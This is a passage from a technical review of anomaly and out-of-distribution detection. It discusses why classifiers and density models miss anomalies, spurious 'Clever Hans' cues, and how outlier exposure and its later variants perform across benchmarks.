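Much of the remaining loss on ImageNet came from irrelevant features. Mahalanobis distance uses every feature, including many unrelated to what makes a particular input anomalous. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, to the features of normal and anomalous inputs together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it recovered nearly all the loss that better scoring could.

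Choosing the directions requires examples of the anomalies, and a choice that helps detect one kind can make another harder to detect. The 32 directions that Li and colleagues computed from ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD made one transformer better at detecting ImageNet-OOD but significantly worse at detecting textures and the iNaturalist plants. A texture and a new species of animal differ from the normal data in different ways, so discarding directions that don't help detect one may remove information needed to detect the other. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant features using normal data alone, but they gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

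The oracle can understate or overstate how well the network's features separate anomalies from normal inputs. It is linear, so it may miss a difference that a curved boundary would capture, and it usually uses only the last layer's features, though an earlier layer may contain more information. With few anomalies, it can also score far too high on its own training data. A linear classifier with 512 features can almost always separate 150 anomalies from 150 normal inputs perfectly, even with shuffled labels, so the AUROC has to be measured on held-out inputs. The anomalies and normal inputs should also come from the same source. If all the anomalies come from one camera and all the normal images from another, the oracle may learn to recognize the camera.

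### Are classifiers the wrong tool?

Li and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion from these results that using a classifier trained only on normal classes to detect anomalies is fundamentally misguided. Training rewards the classifier for separating the known classes from one another, but nothing in the training encourages it to separate all of them from everything else, as a detector must.

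They support this with cases where classifiers are confident about anomalies. On striped textures, every score based on a classifier's logits did about as well as chance. Across 14 image networks, with thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, such scores missed over 60% of anomalies on average. In a test on text, the language model BART classified sentence pairs from one collection, Multi-NLI, with 96.3% accuracy. With the threshold set the same way, a detector using BART's confidence scores accepted more than 95% of pairs from a second collection, SNLI, and more than 92% from a third, QNLI. The SNLI result is less damaging than it looks, because SNLI pairs have the same three labels as Multi-NLI pairs. An operator who only wants to catch inputs that the model can't classify may be happy to accept them.

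Li and colleagues found that common repairs don't remove the problem. Bayesian methods measure how uncertain a network is about its own parameters, but this uncertainty shrinks as normal data accumulates, and in a test with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew. Another repair adds an extra class for anomalies. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as anomalies but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. They argue that outlier exposure has a similar problem, because features that identify one set of outliers often don't identify another.

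The best argument against the strong claim comes from methods that detect more anomalies with the same classifiers. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) builds on the Familiarity Hypothesis. Its attenuation hypothesis is that the usual scores overlook unfamiliar features because the classifier's weights suppress them. To classify well, a network gives each class near-zero weights for many features that matter only to other classes. An unfamiliar object may activate those features unusually, but the near-zero weights remove almost all of that signal from the logit.

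Their method, COSTARR, looks at the features both before and after the weights act on them. It takes the class m with the largest logit and joins the feature vector F to the same vector multiplied, element by element, by that class's weights Wₘ. The result is a longer vector Cₘ = [F, F ⊙ Wₘ]. The method then compares Cₘ with its average μₘ over correctly classified training images of class m:

S = λₘ × ½ × (1 + cos(Cₘ, μₘ)).

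Here λₘ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. A high S means the input is probably normal. For one ImageNet class, the logit averaged 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar images that the network most confidently placed in that class. The average COSTARR scores were proportionally much further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37.

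The table shows results on the hand-checked NINCO images for three of the five networks that Rabinowitz and colleagues tested. They measured overall accuracy on a mixture of known and unfamiliar images, using a threshold they had chosen on other data. PostMax is an earlier method that divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector.

| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Max-Logit | PostMax | COSTARR |
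|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 64.1% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2-H | 73.4% | 73.2% | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| Hiera-H | 74.4% | 72.3% | 75.8% | 78.8% |

In Rabinowitz and colleagues' main comparison, COSTARR came first on all five networks and all four sets of anomalies, though sometimes by very little. The evidence for their explanation of why it works is more mixed. When they removed parts of the method, the results on ResNet-50 depended heavily on the features before weighting. Those features alone scored 68.1% on a related measure of accuracy on NINCO, compared with 36.5% for the weighted features alone and 69.9% for the full method. On Hiera-H, the same three figures were 80.9%, 80.7% and 81.2%, so either set of features alone worked nearly as well as the full method.

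One piece of evidence that Dietterich and Guyer cite for the Familiarity Hypothesis is that unfamiliar objects produce shorter feature vectors than known ones. PostMax relies on unfamiliar objects producing longer ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that neither pattern is consistent across networks and classes.

COSTARR computes its score without any examples of anomalies, but Rabinowitz and colleagues did use 10,000 unfamiliar images to set the threshold. Its results therefore show that a classifier trained only on known classes can contain useful information that the usual scores discard. Li and colleagues similarly found that a good part of the loss they measured came from scoring and not from the features, although no score can recover a distinction that the features lack.

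The strong claim is convincing as a warning that training a classifier doesn't guarantee it will detect any particular anomaly. But it doesn't show that a classifier is useless for the anomalies an operator faces, which the oracle can measure. A classifier can also improve by learning more classes. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, adding 80 classes raised Max-Logit's AUROC by 13 points. The better features helped Mahalanobis distance little, leaving it at only 58.8%, because it doesn't separate the features that matter from the rest.

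### Density models that prefer simple images

Density models can have these problems too, even though they don't learn to separate classes. As noted earlier, models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can rate images of house numbers as more probable than the photographs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) measured this with Glow, a model that can calculate an image's probability density exactly. The paper reported surprisal in bits per dimension, which is an image's total surprisal divided by the number of values it contains. A lower figure means a more probable image.

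| Glow's training data | Normal test images | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST pictures of clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, so the gap of about 1.07 bits per value is roughly 3,300 bits per image. The whole range of scores for house numbers was lower, so a few odd images don't explain the gap. Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, ranked the images the same way. The problem also appeared throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more probable than house numbers.

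Glow converts each image into a list of numbers with a simple distribution, then corrects for how much the conversion stretches or shrinks the space around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected this correction, which seemed to favour house numbers. But when they built a version of Glow in which the correction was the same for every image, house numbers still came out as more probable.

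For this simpler version, they could explain the result mathematically using the averages and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model's density. To see why variance matters, suppose each of the 3,072 values in a normal image varies independently around zero with a variance of 1. The most probable image is then all zeros, a flat grey square, even though the model would almost never generate anything close to it. If a set of anomalies has the same average but half the variance, its images lie closer to the grey square, and their surprisal is about 1,100 bits lower than that of normal images. An image can therefore have a very high density and still be nothing like a typical training image.

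Li and colleagues think the problem lies in using density at all. A detector needs the probability that an input is an anomaly, which depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and p(x) gives only the denominator. In their example, normal inputs are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, while anomalies have mean 2 and variance 1. A perfect model of the normal data scores each number by its distance from zero, so a normal input of −2.5 looks more anomalous than a typical anomaly, and the AUROC is about 85.5%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the normal data very badly, but it then ranks larger numbers as more anomalous, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%. They found a similar conflict in features from ImageNet, where making a density model fit the normal data less well steadily improved its detection of anomalies.

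The design of models like Glow, which other researchers blame, can't be the whole explanation, because PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders have different designs and fail in the same way. An engineer can check whether simplicity is the cause by blurring some normal images. If the blurred copies get lower anomaly scores than the originals, and the misses are mostly plain or smooth images, simplicity is a likely explanation. Collecting more normal photographs of the same kind probably won't help, since the failure isn't in how the model describes normal data. Outlier exposure can help, because it teaches the model to give lower densities to images outside the normal data.

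### Incidental cues

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended gestures from people nearby. Machine learning researchers use the name for models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) looks for this effect in three kinds of detector: an autoencoder; a kernel density estimator, which scores an image by its distance from the training images; and a deep one-class model, which measures distance in a network's feature space.

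For each image, they worked backwards through the detector to divide the anomaly score among the pixels, producing a heat map of the pixels that contributed most. They then measured the similarity between the heat map and a hand-drawn outline of the real defect, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Their Clever Hans score is the detector's AUROC minus this similarity. The table shows the product with the highest Clever Hans score for each detector on MVTec, a collection of photographs of manufactured goods.

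| Detector | Product | AUROC | Similarity to the real defect | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | Wood | 94.7% | 32.1% | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0% | 25.9% | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4% | 20.4% | 76.0 |

The heat maps suggested that the detectors made different mistakes. On a piece of wood with small holes in it, the kernel density estimator responded mostly to the grain. On a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder's score came from fine details around the edge. On an open zipper, the deep one-class model responded to the border between the fabric and the white background. But a high Clever Hans score doesn't prove that a detector relies on the wrong cue. The similarity also falls if the heat map covers only the edge of a real defect, or if the method for producing heat maps is inaccurate.

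Kauffmann and colleagues trace these mistakes mainly to the structure of the detectors, not to the training data. They show that when images have thousands of pixels, a new image is nearly the same distance from every training image, and the kernel density score reduces to roughly ‖x − x̄‖², the squared distance from the average training image x̄. Each piece of wood has its own grain, so it differs from the average over a large area, and this difference outweighs the one caused by a few small holes. A larger training set gives a more accurate average but doesn't fix this.

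A detector that relies on an incidental cue may work well until conditions change. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied D2Neighbors, a detector that scores an image by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the nearest training images. On five MVTec products, it missed only 4% of defects. Its heat maps showed that part of the score came from high frequencies, the fine variations between neighbouring pixels, including in the background. The researchers then shrank the photographs with different software that smooths out this fine detail. Image quality improved, but the share of defects missed rose to 26%.

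Removing the fine detail had lowered the anomaly score of every image, so more defects fell below the threshold. Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the detector by adding a step that blurs each image before scoring it. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for D2Neighbors and PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares small image patches by their features.

| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing |
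|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Resetting the threshold using images from the new software might also have caught some of the missed anomalies, but the detector would still have depended on fine detail and could have failed again after the next change.

A detector can also inherit incidental cues from a pretrained network. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP gave two photographs of garbage trucks a high similarity score partly because both had a text logo in the corner. When they put a logo on every photograph of a truck, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the features that responded most to text restored the accuracy to 85.0%. Two other pretrained networks responded to the people in photographs of fish and very little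 to the fish. An engineer who used such a network to look for unusual fish would have trouble no matter how many normal photographs the detector had.

A heat map shows which region of an input raises the score, but not which property of that region matters. If the map highlights part of a payment card, the detector could be responding to the colour, the texture or the printed text. Explanations in terms of human concepts try to identify the property. CB-SLICE's method of changing one concept at a time needs a special kind of model, but an engineer can do something similar with almost any detector by editing one property of an input and scoring it again. If removing the suspected cue from caught anomalies lowers their scores, and adding it to missed ones raises theirs, the detector depends on the cue. Making the same edits to normal inputs shows whether editing itself changes every score.

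### Matching patterns to causes

A slice can have more than one cause, so an engineer may need several of the checks below. The oracle is a good first check when the detector uses a neural network's features, because it takes little computing time and shows whether to work on the features or the score.

| Pattern in the misses | Likely cause | Check that confirms it | Can more data cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
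| They closely resemble many training examples | The training data contains unnoticed anomalies | Reviewers read the nearest training examples and find anomalies | No, the operator has to remove the bad examples |
| They look like one of the normal classes | The features don't register the difference | The oracle does little better than the detector on held-out examples | Yes, if the network learns new features from extra classes or labelled anomalies, but more of the same normal data is unlikely to help |
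| A different score on the same features catches them | The score gives too little weight to the relevant features | The oracle does much better than the detector | Labelled anomalies can show which features matter, but the choice may not suit other anomalies |
| They contain a familiar object beside an unfamiliar one | The familiar object dominates the score | The unfamiliar object scores as anomalous when cropped, compared with crops of familiar objects | Probably not, and scoring each object separately is more direct |
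| They are plain or smooth, and the detector is a density model | The model gives simple inputs a high density | Blurring normal images lowers their anomaly scores | More normal data probably won't, but auxiliary outliers can |
| They began after a change of equipment or software | The detector relies on an incidental cue | Changing only that cue changes the scores | Sometimes, if the new data covers varied conditions, but removing the cue is more reliable |

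## Outlier exposure: training on examples from outside the normal data

Many deep misses happen because nothing in training required the detector to separate normal inputs from everything else. Outlier exposure (OE), which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds that requirement. An engineer collects auxiliary outliers, which are neither normal data nor the anomalies in the test set. The engineer then trains the detector to treat them as anomalous, in the hope that it will also flag anomalies nobody has collected.

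An alternative to OE is to train on labelled examples of the real anomalies. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant disease, compares OE with a classifier that has an extra class for anomalies. Somebody must know and label the anomalies before training this classifier, which the paper calls a strong and demanding assumption. OE needs only a large set of examples from outside the normal data, which don't have to be the real anomalies.

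### The training objective

OE adds one term to whatever the network was already learning to minimize:

Eᵢₙ[L(f(x), y)] + λ × Eₒᵤₜ[Lₒᵤₜ(f(x′), f(x), y)].

The first term averages the original loss L over normal inputs x with labels y. For a classifier, L is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The second term averages a new loss over auxiliary outliers x′, and λ sets the weight of this term. The form of the new loss depends on how the detector computes its score.

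If the score is the maximum softmax probability, the new loss is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's predictions. With k classes, and f_c(x′) as the probability given to class c, it is

−(1/k) × Σ_c ln f_c(x′).

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The loss is −(ln 0.91 + 9 × ln 0.01) / 10, or 4.15. The loss reaches its minimum, ln 10 or 2.30, when every class has a probability of 0.10, so training moves the prediction towards uniform. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus 0.10. This is 0.81 for "cat" and −0.09 for each of the others, so training lowers the "cat" logit and raises the rest. Once the prediction is uniform, the outlier's anomaly score has risen from −0.91 to −0.10.

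Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, low enough to leave classification accuracy almost unchanged. They tuned it on substitute anomalies instead of the test anomalies. They made the substitutes by damaging normal images, for example by averaging two photographs or cutting one into 16 pieces and shuffling them. An operator with no spare anomalies can tune λ the same way.

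A density model has no classes, so it needs a different loss. Hendrycks and colleagues paired each normal image with an outlier and used

max{0, n + s(x) − s(x′)},

where s is surprisal and n is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the outlier's surprisal exceeds the normal image's by at least n. For an image of 1,024 pixels, suppose the normal image has a surprisal of 5,000 and the outlier 4,500, so that the model ranks them the wrong way round. The loss is 1,524, and it reaches zero only when the gap is 1,024 in the right direction. The same margin should work for other detectors that produce a trainable anomaly score without using classes.

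### Results in 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned copies of their trained classifiers with OE, then compared them with the originals on anomalies that neither version was trained on. Most of the networks and images were small by current standards. For the house-number dataset and the two CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large set of small pictures from the web. For the other two datasets, they came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. The researchers removed any outliers that also appeared in the relevant test sets. The table shows averages over eight or nine sets of anomalies.

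| Normal data | FPR95 without OE | FPR95 with OE | AUROC without OE | AUROC with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

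These improvements are large, but some of the averages look better because they include artificial anomalies. Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-10 were random noise or computer-drawn blobs, and OE reduced the FPR95 on each to below 1%. On the five sets of real images, the average FPR95 fell from 40.3% to 14.9%. Even at an FPR95 of 9.5%, the illustrative detector would raise about 95,000 false alarms a day to catch 95% of its anomalies, and its operator can review only 15,000 flags.

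OE also worked on text, with Wikipedia sentences as outliers. For a classifier that sorts questions by type, OE cut the share of normal questions flagged from 43.5% to 0.8%, with the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalies.

Two changes improved outlier exposure further. The first was to train with outliers from the start, which gave the CIFAR-10 classifier an FPR95 of 6.15%, compared with 9.5% after fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned because it takes less time.

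The second was to change the score to match the loss. OE trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all the classes on outliers, but the maximum softmax probability uses only the largest class probability. Scoring each input by how close its whole prediction is to uniform lowered the average FPR95 from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 28.2% to 19.6% on Places365. This needs no further training, so it is worth trying with any classifier trained with OE.

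### Anomalies that OE did not fix

Some individual results were much worse than the averages.

| Normal data | Anomalies | FPR95 without OE | FPR95 with OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | Scenes from 69 other categories | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, density model | CIFAR-100 photographs | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10, density model | SVHN house numbers | 98.8% | 86.9% |

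In the first three rows, the anomalies are new classes that look a lot like the normal data. The new scenes are probably hard because ImageNet-22K is mostly pictures of objects. A network can learn to recognize those pictures as anomalies without learning to tell one kind of scene from another.

The last row shows the density model's tendency to assign higher probability to simple images, which OE only partly corrected. The model was PixelCNN++, which builds up an image's probability pixel by pixel. Before OE, its AUROC on house numbers was 15.8%, far below chance. OE raised this to 75.8%, so the model usually ranked house numbers as more anomalous than normal photographs. But at the threshold that catches 95% of house numbers, it would still flag 87% of normal photographs, a problem that an operator could miss by looking only at the AUROC. The training outliers were again pictures from the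 web, and perhaps too few were as plain as a house number.

### Choosing the outliers

The choice of outliers has a large effect on the results, and Hendrycks and colleagues ran several small tests that help with it.

Noise is a poor choice of outlier for training. A classifier trained with noisy copies of normal images as outliers quickly memorized what the noise looked like and got no better at detecting anything else, including photographs. OE did make detectors much better at flagging noise when the training outliers were varied photographs.

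Images from a generator did little better. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains a classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images close to the boundary between normal and anomalous. On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised AUROC slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%, but made FPR95 worse, from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network with real outliers then lowered FPR95 to 11.8%. The GAN method's inventors had tuned it separately for each set of anomalies, but Hendrycks and colleagues used its default settings throughout, which is a harder but more realistic test.

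The variety of outlier examples matters more than their quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). Random guessing would score about 17% in these tests.

| Outlier classes | AUPR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5% |
| 30 | 85.1% |
| 50 | 85.3% |

Adding classes beyond 50 barely helped. This test doesn't fully separate variety from quantity, because each extra class also adds images. Two other results separate them better. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images but only ten classes. Yet reducing 80 Million Tiny Images to a sample of 50,000 had a negligible effect on detection. A team therefore needs many kinds of outliers, but not millions of examples.

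A network can learn a shortcut if the outliers differ from the normal data in some trivial way. If all the normal text is in lower case and the outliers contain capitals, the network can minimize the new loss by detecting capital letters alone. Before fine-tuning a model that reads text one character at a time, Hendrycks and colleagues converted the outliers to lower case and removed characters that never occurred in the normal data. They report that making outlier text more like the normal text improved detection significantly. An engineer can look for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on superficial properties, such as the length of a text or the sharpness of an image. If that classifier easily separates the outliers from the normal data, the detector can use the same shortcut.

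The hardest outliers are not always the best to train on. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, the detector improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse at detecting noise and other images with no plausible local structure. A mixture of easy and hard outliers is safer, particularly for an operator who needs to catch both equipment faults and unfamiliar objects.

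The outliers should also not include normal inputs, because OE would train the detector to flag them. The illustrative operator's own unlabelled traffic is therefore unsuitable as a pool of outliers, since 99.9% of it is normal.

### Results on larger collections

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared OE with other training methods on standard benchmarks and on larger ones. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and 300,000 random images as outliers, OE was the best training method. It raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability over six sets of anomalies from 93.4% to 98.6%.

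The larger tests used a bigger network, ResNet-50, and normal data that included ImageNet-1K and collections of birds, cars and aircraft. For each dataset, the anomalies were either new classes from the same subject or familiar classes that looked different. Wang and colleagues tried two sources of outliers, the Places collection of scenes and YFCC15M, which contains about 15 million photographs. The table gives AUROC for Max-Logit, with the figures for new classes averaged over an easy and a hard set.

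| Anomalies | Without OE | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes | 77.7% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| New birds | 83.8% | 76.5% | 72.7% |
| New cars | 88.1% | 84.9% | 77.7% |
| New aircraft | 86.6% | 83.8% | 70.4% |
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| Artistic versions of ImageNet classes | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |

OE made detection worse, apart from a small gain on new ImageNet classes with Places. Wang and colleagues give an overall AUROC of 82.7% without OE, 78.9% with Places and 71.5% with YFCC15M. Averaging their individual results gives 79.1% with Places and 74.0% with YFCC15M, but the order is the same. Some operators would not want to flag the last two kinds of image, since they show familiar classes, but leaving them out doesn't change the order either.

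Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by how close the outliers are to the test anomalies. To measure this, they took each anomaly's features zᵢ and found its K nearest neighbours among the outliers, with features zᵢₖ. The distance between the two sets is the average over all n anomalies:

D = (1 / nK) × Σᵢ Σₖ d(zᵢ, zᵢₖ).

AUROC fell as D increased in both the small and large tests. Wang and colleagues also searched for each anomaly's nearest neighbours among the normal images and outliers together. The neighbours were outliers in the small tests, but were often normal images in the large ones. Replacing the 300,000 random images with YFCC15M in the small tests made the results worse, so the size of the normal collection can't be the whole explanation.

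The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the correlation comes from a few collections that differ in many ways. Contamination may also have contributed. More than half of the Places images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked showed ImageNet-1K objects, and using such images as outliers would train a classifier to be less confident about objects it should recognize. But the new ImageNet classes were the only case where Places helped, so contamination probably wasn't the main problem.

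The breadth of the normal data seems to matter too. In the 2018 experiments, after training with the same pool of outliers, the average FPR95 was 0.1% for house numbers, 9.5% for ten kinds of object and 38.5% for a hundred. House numbers are so uniform that almost any photograph differs from them in ways that other anomalies share. This would explain why training on photographs helped the house-number classifier detect emojis and other icons, lowering its FPR95 on them from 11.4% to 0.3%. When the normal data is broader, anomalies have fewer differences from it in common. If this is right, OE should suit a camera that inspects one product better than a system that has to recognize everything in a city.

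### Later variants

Most later work keeps the two-part objective and changes either the loss on outliers or the outliers themselves.

**Energy-based losses** replace the uniform target by training the network to keep a gap between the energies of normal inputs and outliers. A classifier's energy is −ln Σₖ exp(ℓₖ), where ℓₖ is the logit for class k, and it is usually lower for normal inputs. The uniform loss depends only on the differences between logits. If all ten logits are 5, or all ten are 0, the prediction is uniform and the loss is the same. The energy is −7.3 in the first case and −2.3 in the second, so an energy-based loss can also use the overall size of the logits.

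*AOE* (2026) also criticizes the uniform target, arguing that it shrinks the margin between normal data and anomalies. If an outlier looks somewhat like a cat, training the network to give "cat" and "truck" equal probabilities teaches it to ignore a real resemblance. *AOE* instead divides the network's logits by a learned temperature and uses the softened prediction as the target. With logits of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "truck", the ordinary prediction is 98% cat. A temperature of 4 changes the target to 73%, which is less confident but still ranks "cat" above "truck". The paper reports consistent improvements, but notes that the advantage shrinks when outliers are very unlike the normal classes, because the softened targets are then almost uniform.

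**Outlier mining** changes which outliers the network sees. It scores a large pool of outliers with the current detector and concentrates on the informative ones, usually those that the detector comes close to accepting. According to Wang and colleagues, a method called ATOM aims to resist attackers by combining mining with adversarial training, which alters inputs to make them harder to detect, and treats the altered inputs as a special kind of anomaly. Mining can make better use of a broad pool, but it can't find outliers that the pool doesn't contain. It also carries a risk seen in 2018, when giving hard outliers extra weight slightly weakened the detection of noise.

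**Synthesized outliers** are meant to fill gaps in the outlier pool. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists three approaches. MixOE blends the pixels of a normal image with those of an outlier, DivOE alters outliers with adversarial changes, and DREAM-OOD generates realistic images with a diffusion model. The poor results with GANs in 2018 may not apply to these methods, since image generators have improved greatly and two of the three methods start from real outliers.

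Other methods create outliers as lists of features instead of images. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes one of them, VOS, which estimates how each normal class's features vary and then draws points from the unlikely edges of that distribution. *BootOOD* (2025) also makes its outliers from the features of normal inputs and needs no real ones. These methods are useful when outliers are hard to collect. However, if a network's features don't distinguish foxes from cats, training on outliers made from those features probably won't fix this.

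*Predictive Sample Assignment* describes another problem with ordinary OE. If the outliers come from a different collection than the normal data, the detector may learn to recognize the collection by its cameras or image processing instead of learning to recognize unfamiliar content. Some methods therefore take their outliers from an unlabelled mixture and filter out the normal examples by clustering. This is more practical when the mixture contains plenty of anomalies.

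Shen and colleagues' own method, RecOE, works on the network's features instead of its predictions. It learns two flat surfaces, or subspaces, in the space of features. The columns of a matrix Uᵢₙ define one, which should fit normal data, and the columns of Uₒᵤₜ define the other, which should fit the outliers. The error from projecting an input's features z onto a subspace is

e(z; U) = ‖z − UUᵀz‖².

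Training adds three terms to the classifier's usual loss:

- A fitting term keeps normal inputs close to the normal subspace and outliers close to the outlier subspace.
- A separation term penalizes any input that lies too close to the wrong subspace.
- An orthogonality term discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions.

The network's features change along with the subspaces. To score a new input, RecOE subtracts the input's error on the outlier subspace from its error on the normal one. An input with errors of 0.1 on the normal subspace and 0.6 on the outlier subspace scores −0.5, while one with the errors reversed scores 0.5 and is more anomalous. Bouman and Heskes found that linear autoencoders accept points extremely far from the normal data. RecOE should have less of this weakness because it first centres the features and scales them to a standard length.

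Shen and colleagues report state-of-the-art results, with significant gains over recent methods. They illustrate the method with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and scenes from the iSUN dataset as anomalies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ordinary OE already had an AUROC of 98.6% on that pair, leaving little room for improvement. Gains on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a variant will solve the problem Wang and colleagues found on larger collections. Like ordinary OE, RecOE also depends on its outlier pool, because its second subspace can represent only the kinds of difference that appear there.

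### Does OE leave the underlying problem in place?

A detector has to decide whether an input belongs to the normal data at all, but a classifier trained with outlier exposure (OE) still has only the normal classes to choose from. OE teaches the classifier to be uncertain about some inputs outside those classes, but Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which class an input belongs to from evidence that it belongs to none. They also doubt that features learned from one set of outliers will identify another.

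To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure (OE), using images from 597 other classes as outliers. OE improved detection on most of the sets of new classes, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits. They attribute the exception to how different the digits are from the photographs in the other sets.

They also found that accuracy fell significantly on normal images and by more than 10% on images in which familiar objects looked different. These images included photographs of the same classes from other collections and copies of CIFAR-10 images with added blur, fog or noise. A network trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs may also give low confidence on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. *BootOOD* likewise warns that making a classifier accommodate many kinds of outlier can reduce its accuracy.

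Li and colleagues' accuracy results conflict with those from 2018. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate was 5.16% without outlier exposure, 5.27% after fine-tuning with it, and 4.26% when the network trained with it from the start. The two teams used different networks and outliers, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Outlier exposure evidently doesn't always reduce accuracy, but the 2018 figures cover only ordinary test images and can't rule out the loss that Li and colleagues found on altered ones.

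A team can also avoid losing classification accuracy by keeping the original classifier for its predictions and using a fine-tuned copy only to compute the anomaly score. Running two networks takes more computing power. The copy may still raise false alarms on familiar objects in fog or poor light, and the team should measure these separately.

The conceptual objection seems too strong, though it is harder to answer. Li and colleagues say a detector needs the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x). Normal data gives no information about the numerator, but OE gives some by using the auxiliary outliers in place of the unknown anomalies. This works to the extent that the outliers resemble the anomalies, which is consistent with what Wang and colleagues found about distance.

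OE can also change the features a network learns, as well as training its last step to give less confident outputs. Wang and colleagues compared the strongest activation in each part of a network for normal images and anomalies. With OE, the two groups looked similar in the early layers but were easier to tell apart in the later ones than in a network with ordinary training. The new features may not help with the anomalies an operator meets, however. The OE detector that Yoon and colleagues tested did much worse on generated house numbers than on real ones.

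### When to choose OE

Outlier exposure makes sense when the misses are deep, the oracle test shows that the network's features don't capture how the misses differ from normal data, and the operator expects new kinds of anomaly as well as the ones already found. It is also worth trying on a density model that assigns higher likelihood to simple images, provided that the outliers include plenty of simple ones. If a different score or a lower threshold would catch the misses, either change is easier and less risky.

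If a detector is weak on a single slice with plenty of labelled examples, labelled training can target that weakness directly, which OE can't. For example, the illustrative operator has 150 anomalies with attribute A, and the detector missed 78 of them. The other 52 deep misses have no known pattern, so they are a better reason to use OE.

The operator must also be able to find suitable outliers. Photographs and ordinary text are easy to collect in quantity, but *AP-OOD* (2026) cites translation from a less widely spoken language as a case where outliers are hard to collect. It also cites detecting faults from the sound of industrial machines, where recordings of healthy machines are plentiful but faults are too rare to provide much variety. In such cases, the only practical options may be to synthesize outliers or use a method that can learn from a few real ones.

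Before training, a team can use Wang and colleagues' nearest-neighbour search to check whether a pool of outliers resembles the detector's misses. Suppose the operator in the example mixes equal numbers of normal events and candidate outliers, then finds the nearest neighbour in this mix for each of the 52 misses. If 40 of the neighbours are outliers, the pool covers the right region and is worth trying. If only 5 are, most of the misses look more like normal data than like anything in the pool, and OE with that pool is unlikely to catch them. The features for this search should come from a different network than the detector, because the detector's own features may not capture what distinguishes the misses from normal data.

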